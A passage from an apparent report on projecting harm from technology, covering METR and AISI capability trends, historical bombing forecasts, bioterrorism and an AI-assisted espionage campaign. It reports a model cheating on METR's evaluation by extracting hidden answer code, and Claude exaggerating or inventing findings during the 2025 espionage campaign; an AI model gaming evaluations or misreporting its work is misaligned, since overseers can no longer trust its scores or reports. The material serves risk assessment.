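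METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) added some tasks, removed others and recalculated the doubling time as 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of that difference comes from the choice of years, but the tasks matter too. For models released since 2024, the old tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of the much older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line through the same models steeper. METR said that the overall change was within its margin of error and that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

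METR updated its evidence again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

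The table shows what each of these rates would mean two years later for a system that can now complete a one-week task.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | About 7 months | 11 weeks |
| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 48 weeks |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 2 years |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | About 3.6 months | Nearly 2 years |
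| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | Nearly 6 years |

These projections all come from the same organisation and the same kind of test, yet the longest is about 27 times the shortest. Someone assessing whether AI could do most of a large team's work for a small group of attackers might dismiss the danger if the projection were 11 weeks but treat it as urgent if it were six years.

Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longest record available, which here would mean the seven-month doubling. But they tested costs, and they note that a shorter record can work better if the underlying trend has changed. METR's data suggest that it has. A fit that starts in 2024 covers less than three years, though, so uncertainty about the trend would be a large part of the error in a two-year projection from it.

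The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to companies' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, a method of training models through trial and reward. This spending can't grow faster than total spending for long, so the post's author expected progress to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to almost exactly tenfold growth a year. If that figure is right, the slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, although changes in the tasks make a close comparison unreliable.

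Other evidence points to faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who extended the earlier trend from that month would have predicted only about half of the next year's improvement.

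METR's estimates of current ability are also uncertain. In May 2026 it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. That represents about 11 months of progress if horizons double every 89 days, or more than two years if they double every seven months.

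Cheating by models adds to the difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating, so two careful evaluators could have given the same model very different scores.

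The tests may also be easier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extensions of METR's trend greatly exaggerate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. In OpenAI's measurements of its own work, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those projections implied.

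METR accepts part of this criticism, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI systems do worse on messier ones. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found progress accelerating, and four months at one company is a short record for judging a trend. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that an AI system with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week, but it is weaker evidence about how fast that ability will grow.

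METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a longer horizon on them is more relevant to a cyberattack than to an attack that requires people to make and deliver physical weapons. METR expects horizons in different fields to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an assessor can't apply its software figures to laboratory or factory work without separate measurements.

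## When does projection predict too much harm?

In the 1930s British planners made the same kind of projection as Aguirre's estimate for drones. They multiplied the number of people killed or injured per ton of bombs in an earlier war by the tonnage they expected Germany to drop. Actual casualties in the Second World War were far lower than they had projected.

### The forecast of 600,000 dead

*The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social policy, traces the forecast to German air raids on London in 1917 and 1918. In 16 night raids, an estimated 21 tons of bombs killed 270 people and injured 818, or 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

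The expected bomb load grew much faster than the evidence about what bombs do. The Air Staff raised its estimate of the most that Germany might drop in a day from 150 tons in 1934 to 644 in 1937, and allowed for as much as 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, estimated that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, according to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. At 50 casualties per ton, those totals imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

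Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, as Titmuss reports in *Arithmetic of Stress*. The government's count, in Hansard's *Enemy Bombing Raids*, had reached 57,468 by the end of September 1944.

| Input | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped on Britain | 36,000 tons in 60 days (implied) | 71,000 tons in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 | 15 to 20 |
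| Deaths per ton in large cities | About 17 | 4 to 5 |
| Total deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

Germany eventually dropped nearly twice the tonnage in the forecast and killed a tenth as many people. The planners expected the bombs to fall much faster than they did. They thought London might receive close to 10,000 tons in a fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the entire war. But if Germany had dropped all 36,000 tons in the forecast on large cities within 60 days, the real rate of 4 to 5 deaths per ton would have meant 144,000 to 180,000 deaths. Correcting the death rate alone therefore removes at least 70% of the forecast deaths. Titmuss also concludes that the casualty rate was the main error and the tonnage a lesser one.

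### Where the casualty rate went wrong

The Air Staff's figure of 50 casualties per ton rested on poor data. Another official history put the bombs dropped in the 16 raids at about 24.5 tons instead of 21. The casualties also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter, and neither number would have risen in proportion to the weight of German bombs. These corrections lower the rate to about 38 per ton, still around twice the rate in large cities in 1940 and 1941.

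London at night was also an unusually crowded target. All the raids on Britain in the First World War killed 1,413 people, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), and caused 4,820 casualties in total, or about 16 per ton of bombs. In the Second World War, the rate was about 4 per ton nationally and about 16 in London. Both nationally and in London, a ton of bombs caused between a quarter and a third as many casualties as it had in the First World War.

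In 1938 the Home Office's air-raid department raised its already high estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs to 72, after receiving reports that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in a few raids on Barcelona that March. About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War, which showed that 730 tons had fallen on the city and caused 17.2 casualties per ton, almost exactly the rate British cities later experienced. Titmuss could not establish whether all the ministries concerned ever saw the lower figure. The official rate was based on a few exceptionally deadly raids, and anyone who estimates a weapon's effect from its most notorious attack is likely to overestimate it too.

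By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's estimates, so it used them to calculate a need for 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. In April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. The government gave too little thought to homelessness, although bombing drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed. An exaggerated death toll can thus waste money and also draw attention away from the harm that does occur.

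### Harm per weapon falls as people adapt

Even perfect data from 1918 would not have justified assuming a constant rate of casualties per ton of bombs. Titmuss points out that thousands of tons a day would have thinned London's population, as people fled, died or went to hospitals elsewhere, so each later ton would have hurt fewer people. This effect could be large. In records from early 1941, districts with fewer than five people per acre suffered 2.9 casualties per ton, compared with about 20 in districts with more than 40 people per acre.

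Suppose a city suffers 1,000 casualties on the first day of an attack, and the same weight of bombs falls every day for 60 days. An assessor who assumes a constant casualty rate would forecast 60,000 casualties. If people's precautions lower the rate by 5% a day, the total is about 19,000. The forecast would be about three times the actual number, even though the assessor was right about the weapon and the first day.

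Any drone calculation with a fixed success rate leaves out adaptation, though both sides in Ukraine have adapted quickly. The power-grid study made a similar error by leaving out load shedding.

### The missing skills of Aum Shinrikyo

A projection can also predict too much harm if the assessor assumes that an attacker with money and equipment can make a weapon work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, roughly two dozen properties, and millions of dollars for unconventional weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 it repeatedly tried to make and spread biological weapons but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with them. It had more success with chemical weapons, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

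*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account, based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He stresses that the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and can't easily get from reading. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had no practical experience with bacteria.

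Poor organisation made things worse. Priorities changed with the leader's whims, and the cult dismantled its facilities in 1990 when it feared a police raid. Leitenberg (2018) adds in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that the programme's head told two colleagues he had mastered in two weeks a procedure that a trained researcher had tried and failed to master for six months. Neither colleague worked on the programme, so it seems nobody able to check the claim did so.

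Bleek thinks several obstacles would each have been enough to stop the cult, so it would probably have failed even if it had overcome one of them. Projections about AI often assume that removing one obstacle is enough for an attack to succeed. As an invented example, if an attack has four stages and a group has a 30% chance of completing each stage it reaches, its overall chance of success is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A tool that guaranteed success at one stage would raise that to 2.7%. The risk would more than triple, which is serious, but the attack would still fail about 97 times in 100.

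American assessments after 2001 often skipped these stages. According to Leitenberg, official studies simulated the spread of biological agents millions of times, varying wind, temperature and humidity, but assumed that the attacker already had a high-quality product and could release it as the model required. They did not assess who could make or release such a product, and so in effect set the chance of success at both steps at 100%.

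Leitenberg had criticised such assessments since at least 2004, so he had a position to defend when he looked back. He also stresses a case that points the other way, the anthrax letters of 2001, which he attributes to a highly trained researcher at America's leading biodefence laboratory. That researcher already had the skills that Aum lacked, so the shortage of skill that protects against most people would not have protected against this attack.

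Bleek doesn't take too much comfort from the cult's failure either, because it owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a later group might be less inept. Aum also kept trying after each failure. CNAS (2011) quotes a warning about such groups from Danzig, who led the research, and his co-authors: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded."

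### From benchmarks to a laboratory

AI could in principle supply some of the missing skill. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which might mean that a beginner with such a model could do an expert's laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in a randomised trial.

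In one study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

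Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who did not have AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group, about five times the actual rate, and 12% for the internet group, about twice the actual rate.

The AI users did better on some measures. They had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success a little or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after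 seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The participants' difficulties fit the account of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models also made errors that beginners could not recognise. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

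The result leaves open how much current models would help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Later gains on software tasks don't show how much more a current model would help with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, because newer systems make fewer biological errors and people are getting better at using them.

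The trial was also easier than a real attack because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one project. It is therefore good evidence that test scores in 2025 exaggerated what beginners could do, but we can learn little from it about what a skilled group could do with a model from late 2026.

### Intent and easier weapons

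British planners in the 1930s also tended to treat what Germany could do as what it would do. They expected an all-out attack on London at the start of the war, but it came a year later, in September 1940. In 1938 they planned for a German bomb load that was one-quarter gas, though the responsible department called the use of gas "problematical". Britain had already made 19.5 million gas-mask containers by the end of 1937. Germany had chemical weapons throughout the war but never dropped them on British cities.

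Nobody in 1938 could safely have assumed that outcome, and the masks may have made gas less attractive to Germany. Preparing for a capability can be sensible even when its use is unlikely. The error is to treat a planning assumption as a forecast. Leitenberg similarly distinguishes an armed group's capability from its likely behaviour. He expects Hezbollah not to pursue unconventional weapons, although it is well organised, controls territory and has more military strength than most groups that have shown an interest in them.

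An attacker may also have an easier way to do the same harm. Insurgents in Iraq added chemicals to some of their bombs between 2004 and 2007. Leitenberg reports that the chemicals had little effect, while the explosives were as deadly as before. Islamic State later used chemical weapons in dozens of alleged attacks in Iraq and Syria, with few reported injuries and no reported deaths. According to Bleek, Aum's leader concluded from his group's failures that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

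For an assessor, the relevant harm is what a new weapon adds. If a group could kill 50 people with explosives and 60 with a more complicated new weapon, the new weapon adds ten deaths, and the group may reasonably decide that the difference isn't worth the risk of failure. This argument is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because few attackers other than nuclear-armed states can already kill a million people.

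### What a quiet decade rules out

After the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. This had not happened by 2018, but that is weaker evidence that they were wrong than it seems.

Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p and stays the same, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find which values of p the quiet years rule out at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

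p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten years this gives 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. If the true yearly probability were 26%, ten quiet years in a row would occur only 5% of the time. At the 5% level, ten quiet years therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above 26%.

| Years without an event | Yearly probabilities ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 25 | Above 11% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
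| 100 | Above 3.0% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial produces no serious side effects. Their usual shortcut is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. For ten years, the rule would give 30% instead of 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a formula that lets the analyst choose the confidence level. At 80% confidence, the quiet decade would rule out yearly probabilities above about 15%.

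A yearly probability of 2% is far below any of these limits for a decade, and it would leave an 82% chance of ten years without such an attack. Yet a 2% yearly chance of a million deaths is an average of 20,000 deaths a year. A government can't tell from a decade without an attack whether it faces that risk or one a hundred times smaller.

Years without an attack are some evidence that the risk is lower. Someone who began by thinking a 10% and a 1% yearly chance of an attack equally likely should, after ten years without one, put the chance that the lower figure is right at about 72%. The evidence is stronger against confident forecasts. A 2001 forecast of a 90% chance of an attack within ten years implies a yearly chance of about 21%, and only a 2% chance of reaching 2018 without one. A forecast of 50% implies a 31% chance of the same result, so it could easily have been reasonable.

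The calculation assumes a constant risk, but people who project technology forward usually expect the danger to grow. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe had started at 1% and risen by one percentage point a year, the chance of ten years without one would still have been 57%, and the risk in the eleventh year would be 11%. A conditional projection is even harder to refute. Turchin projected that drones would threaten humanity only after they met his conditions on price and range, so the lack of a catastrophe before then doesn't count against his projection.

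*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who have seen no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The same question applies to attacks. The authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks in 1990, so anyone counting known attempts soon afterwards would have missed them. Failed attempts, once discovered, are more informative than years without known attacks because they show where attackers got stuck, but there are few of them. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons in airborne form. Neither caused mass deaths. By the same formula, no successes in two attempts rules out only success rates above 78%.

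### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Predicted harm may also fail to occur because people acted on the warning. Fiat Chrysler fixed the flaw in its Jeeps after the researchers' warning, so the absence of crashes afterward doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated. But people whose warnings were mistaken can also claim to have prevented harm, so such claims need checking.

The most direct check is to measure the disputed input separately from the outcome. In the Jeep case, the researchers had already shown on a moving car that the takeover worked. In the bombing case, the rate of 50 casualties per ton was faulty from the start, whatever the government did later.

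Titmuss accepts that protective measures may partly explain the low death toll, but he also blames uncritical use of the evidence, too little research on bombs and an exaggerated view of German air power. He does not say how much each contributed. If shelters and evacuation halved the casualty rate, which is a generous assumption, the rate without them would have been 30 to 40 per ton. That is still below the planners' 50 and about half of their later 72, so prevention and error would both have contributed.

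It also helps to ask whether people carried out the precautions. The official scheme for the first evacuation moved only 45% of the people planners had expected, according to The Spectator's (1950) review of Titmuss's book. That weaker protection is harder to credit with the whole difference between predicted and actual harm. The case is even clearer for mental illness. Psychiatrists had warned in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, but their consulting rooms were deserted when the bombing began, so treatment can't have prevented the predicted wave of illness.

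When only some people were protected, an assessor can compare them with the rest. If a warning was sound, the harm should appear among those who ignored it or could not act on it. London's crowded central boroughs had about three times the casualty rate of its outer ones, which is good evidence that moving people even a short distance saved lives.

Bioterrorism is harder to judge. Leitenberg says that Al-Qaeda's efforts failed because it had neither a suitable pathogen nor competent staff, which suggests that the forecasters had overestimated the attackers. But security may have contributed to such failures. Bleek believes that Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes because it feared that the police could trace a purchase, although Leitenberg says it placed at least one direct order. If this fear led the cult to use worse materials, controls prevented some harm that a record of foiled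 plots would not show.

Forecasts are easier to judge later if forecasters state in advance how much harm they expect with and without a countermeasure. If the Air Staff had published separate casualty rates for crowded and evacuated cities, the raids of 1940 would have tested both.

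## When does projection predict too little harm?

In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of drawing useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was still thinking about it at a London traffic light when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, as Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard*. Less than twelve years later, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a single atomic bomb.

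No trend in explosives pointed to that bomb. Even Szilard's idea wouldn't have helped a forecaster much, because Szilard knew of no element that would keep the reaction going, and the patent he applied for in 1934 didn't describe a bomb. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that made the weapon possible, only in 1938. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that this was less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion.

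### The size of the jump

Grace (2015), written for the research group AI Impacts, measures how far the atomic bomb departed from the earlier trend in explosives. It compares how many tree stumps a fixed weight of explosive could blow up. A weight that could destroy one stump in the year 800 could destroy just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

On these figures, explosives took about 1,130 years to triple in power. At that rate, a further 3,000-fold rise, or about 7.3 triplings (log 3,000 / log 3), would have taken roughly 8,000 years. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or over 3,000 years under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

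Because an atomic bomb weighed far less than the ordinary bombs needed to kill as many people, one aircraft could do far more harm. At the wartime rate of 4 to 5 deaths per ton in large British cities, killing the 140,000 people who died in Hiroshima would have taken 28,000 to 35,000 tons of ordinary bombs.

Explosive power per dollar made no such jump. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for explosive power equal to a ton of TNT, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Adding the cost of developing the bomb raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, an assessor who tracked explosive power per dollar would probably have noticed nothing unusual in 1945.

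### How often trends jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for similar jumps in other technologies. It measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than it would have at the previous rate of progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it delivers 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

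The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were at least a century. Many of the 88 came from sparse or irregular records, where almost any new point might look surprising. They judged that 14 of the jumps of a century or more clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump.

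That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched specifically for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they gathered about ninety suggestions from sources such as Facebook and Quora questions, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. They then pursued promising cases with usable data. A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, checked 50 technologies and estimated that about 4 (8%) would show a jump that AI Impacts would count as large and clear. Its author thought even this estimate might be too high.

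AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year. If a projection relies on five independent trends for 20 years, the chance that at least one of them jumps is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If the true rate is a quarter of that average, in line with the lower estimate, the chance is about 2.5%. The average covers long periods with poor records, so it may be a weak guide to a fast-moving field.

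Even a small chance of a jump can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an assessor projects from the trend that a future attack would kill 10,000 people, but there is a 2.5% chance that a jump makes it a hundred times deadlier. The expected toll is 0.975 × 10,000 + 0.025 × 1,000,000, or 34,750 deaths. More than 70% of those expected deaths come from the unlikely case, which the projection leaves out.

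None of this shows that AI capabilities themselves will jump. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the celebrated system AlexNet appeared in 2012. It also sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which it thinks caused the jump in explosives.

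### Under-prediction without new physics

Often the technology that a projection misses already exists but doesn't yet appear in the data the forecaster follows. Ships held the speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic until 1919, when a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aircraft had been getting faster for more than a decade, but their speed didn't affect the record until one had the range to cross the ocean. Forecasts of military drones that omitted FPV drones failed similarly because they followed the wrong category of machine.

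Two technologies can also combine to cause harm that projecting each one separately would miss. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could have carried a payload across the Atlantic at roughly 10,000 knots. With a nuclear warhead, it could destroy a city within half an hour of launch, whereas ordinary explosives would have damaged only a few buildings at great expense.

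It is easy to underestimate the harm from several improvements combined, because their effects can multiply. In an invented example, an attacker launches 20,000 drones, and 20% of them reach a victim and kill one person each, for 4,000 deaths. Producing ten times as many drones would raise the toll to 40,000, while software that tripled the success rate would raise it to 12,000. Both changes together would raise it to 120,000, but an assessor who studied each one separately and added the extra deaths would expect only 48,000.

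Production can rise abruptly when a war or a profitable market funds it, as when Ukraine went from making thousands of drones a year to making millions. The Manhattan Project spent about $26 billion in 2014 dollars to build the first atomic bombs. A peacetime forecast based on earlier spending on explosives research would hardly have included that much.

Attackers may also use existing technology in a new way. On 11 September 2001, 19 men hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Airliners had flown for decades, and hijackings were familiar, but hijackers had usually wanted hostages, money or a flight somewhere else. An assessor who measured terrorism by the explosives that groups could make or buy would have missed the danger, because the hijackers used the airlines' own aircraft and fuel as weapons.

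The September 11 attacks killed far fewer than a million people, and people began to adapt the same morning. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned about the other attacks by telephone and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field. A new use for an old object is most dangerous the first time, before anyone has prepared for it. For such a use to cause harm on a catastrophic scale, the first attack would have to be very large, or defenders would have to be unable to adapt.

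### AI as a supply of skill and labour

Projection may predict too little harm if it assumes that attackers' lack of skill will keep limiting them. Assessments of terrorism have often made this assumption with good reason, since Aum Shinrikyo had money and equipment but couldn't make its biological weapons work. But general-purpose AI can help with many kinds of work. A model that can write software, explain an experiment and plan purchases could help at several stages of quite different attacks, whereas a better drone battery only improves drones.

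In the earlier example of a four-stage attack, the group had a 30% chance at each stage, and a tool guaranteed success at only one of them. Suppose instead that AI raised the chance at every stage to 60%. The overall chance of success would rise 16-fold, from about 0.8% (0.3⁴) to about 13% (0.6⁴). An assessor who considered only one stage at a time would miss most of that increase.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees signs that the limit is weakening. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that some barriers confining risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". A summary from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that models were helping non-experts succeed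 at laboratory work previously beyond them. But the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit on its main test, so the size of the effect is unsettled.

The usual reply is that an attacker with perfect instructions still has to obtain materials, test the weapon and deliver it. The history of the atomic bomb supports this. Factories and fissile material took 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget, so even if all the other work had been free, the cost would have fallen only from about $26 billion to $23 billion.

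In the four-stage example, suppose that AI raises the chance of success to 60% at three stages but can't help with the fourth, which requires a controlled material and stays at 30%. The overall chance is then about 6.5%, half of what it would be if AI helped at every stage but still eight times the starting figure. If the group had only a 1% chance of getting the material, its overall chance would be about 0.2%. The reply therefore implies a ceiling on the risk, which depends on the scarcest thing that AI can't provide.

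For nuclear weapons, the ceiling is low for almost everyone except states. It is higher for weapons made from common materials. The reply is weakest for cyberattacks, because an attacker can test software on a private copy of the target's systems and deliver it over the internet. Skilled labour is also a large part of the cost of an attack, and AI can do more and more of that work.

### What AISI measured in cybersecurity

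AISI has tracked how well models do this kind of work, using self-contained hacking tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system. AISI reports each model's time horizon, as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

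Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of an espionage case also cited evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The next table extends each rate to show how much the choice of rate matters.

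| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 5.5-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 18-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |

Anyone who used AISI's November estimate to plan two years ahead would have prepared for less than a quarter of the growth implied by its February estimate.

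The measurements cover a small part of hacking. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks, including few of the longest, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, so the test couldn't show how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

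AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what a model could do with more tokens. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens lengthened one model's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

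AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models that beat its trend were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out. That makes it less likely that one unusual model produced the result, but the tasks could still have been unrepresentative.

AISI had better evidence of sustained work from its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that take many steps to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts, and it solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

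AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security than the first ranges, and its designers hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

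This result makes an isolated break in the spring look less likely. AISI now says it has no evidence that the acceleration will slow, but that isn't evidence that it will continue. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

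Companies can restrict access to their best models, but the protection may not last long. AISI found that a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months in AISI's cyber tests. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Anyone who assumes that only a few companies will control a capability for years is therefore likely to predict too little harm, unless the gap widens again.

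### The espionage campaign of 2025

Tests can't show whether attackers will use a capability. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code software against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. China's foreign ministry said that China doesn't support hacking.

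Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one part of the operation, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

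Several security specialists doubted the account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let others recognise the attack, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator who had warned about the attack that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

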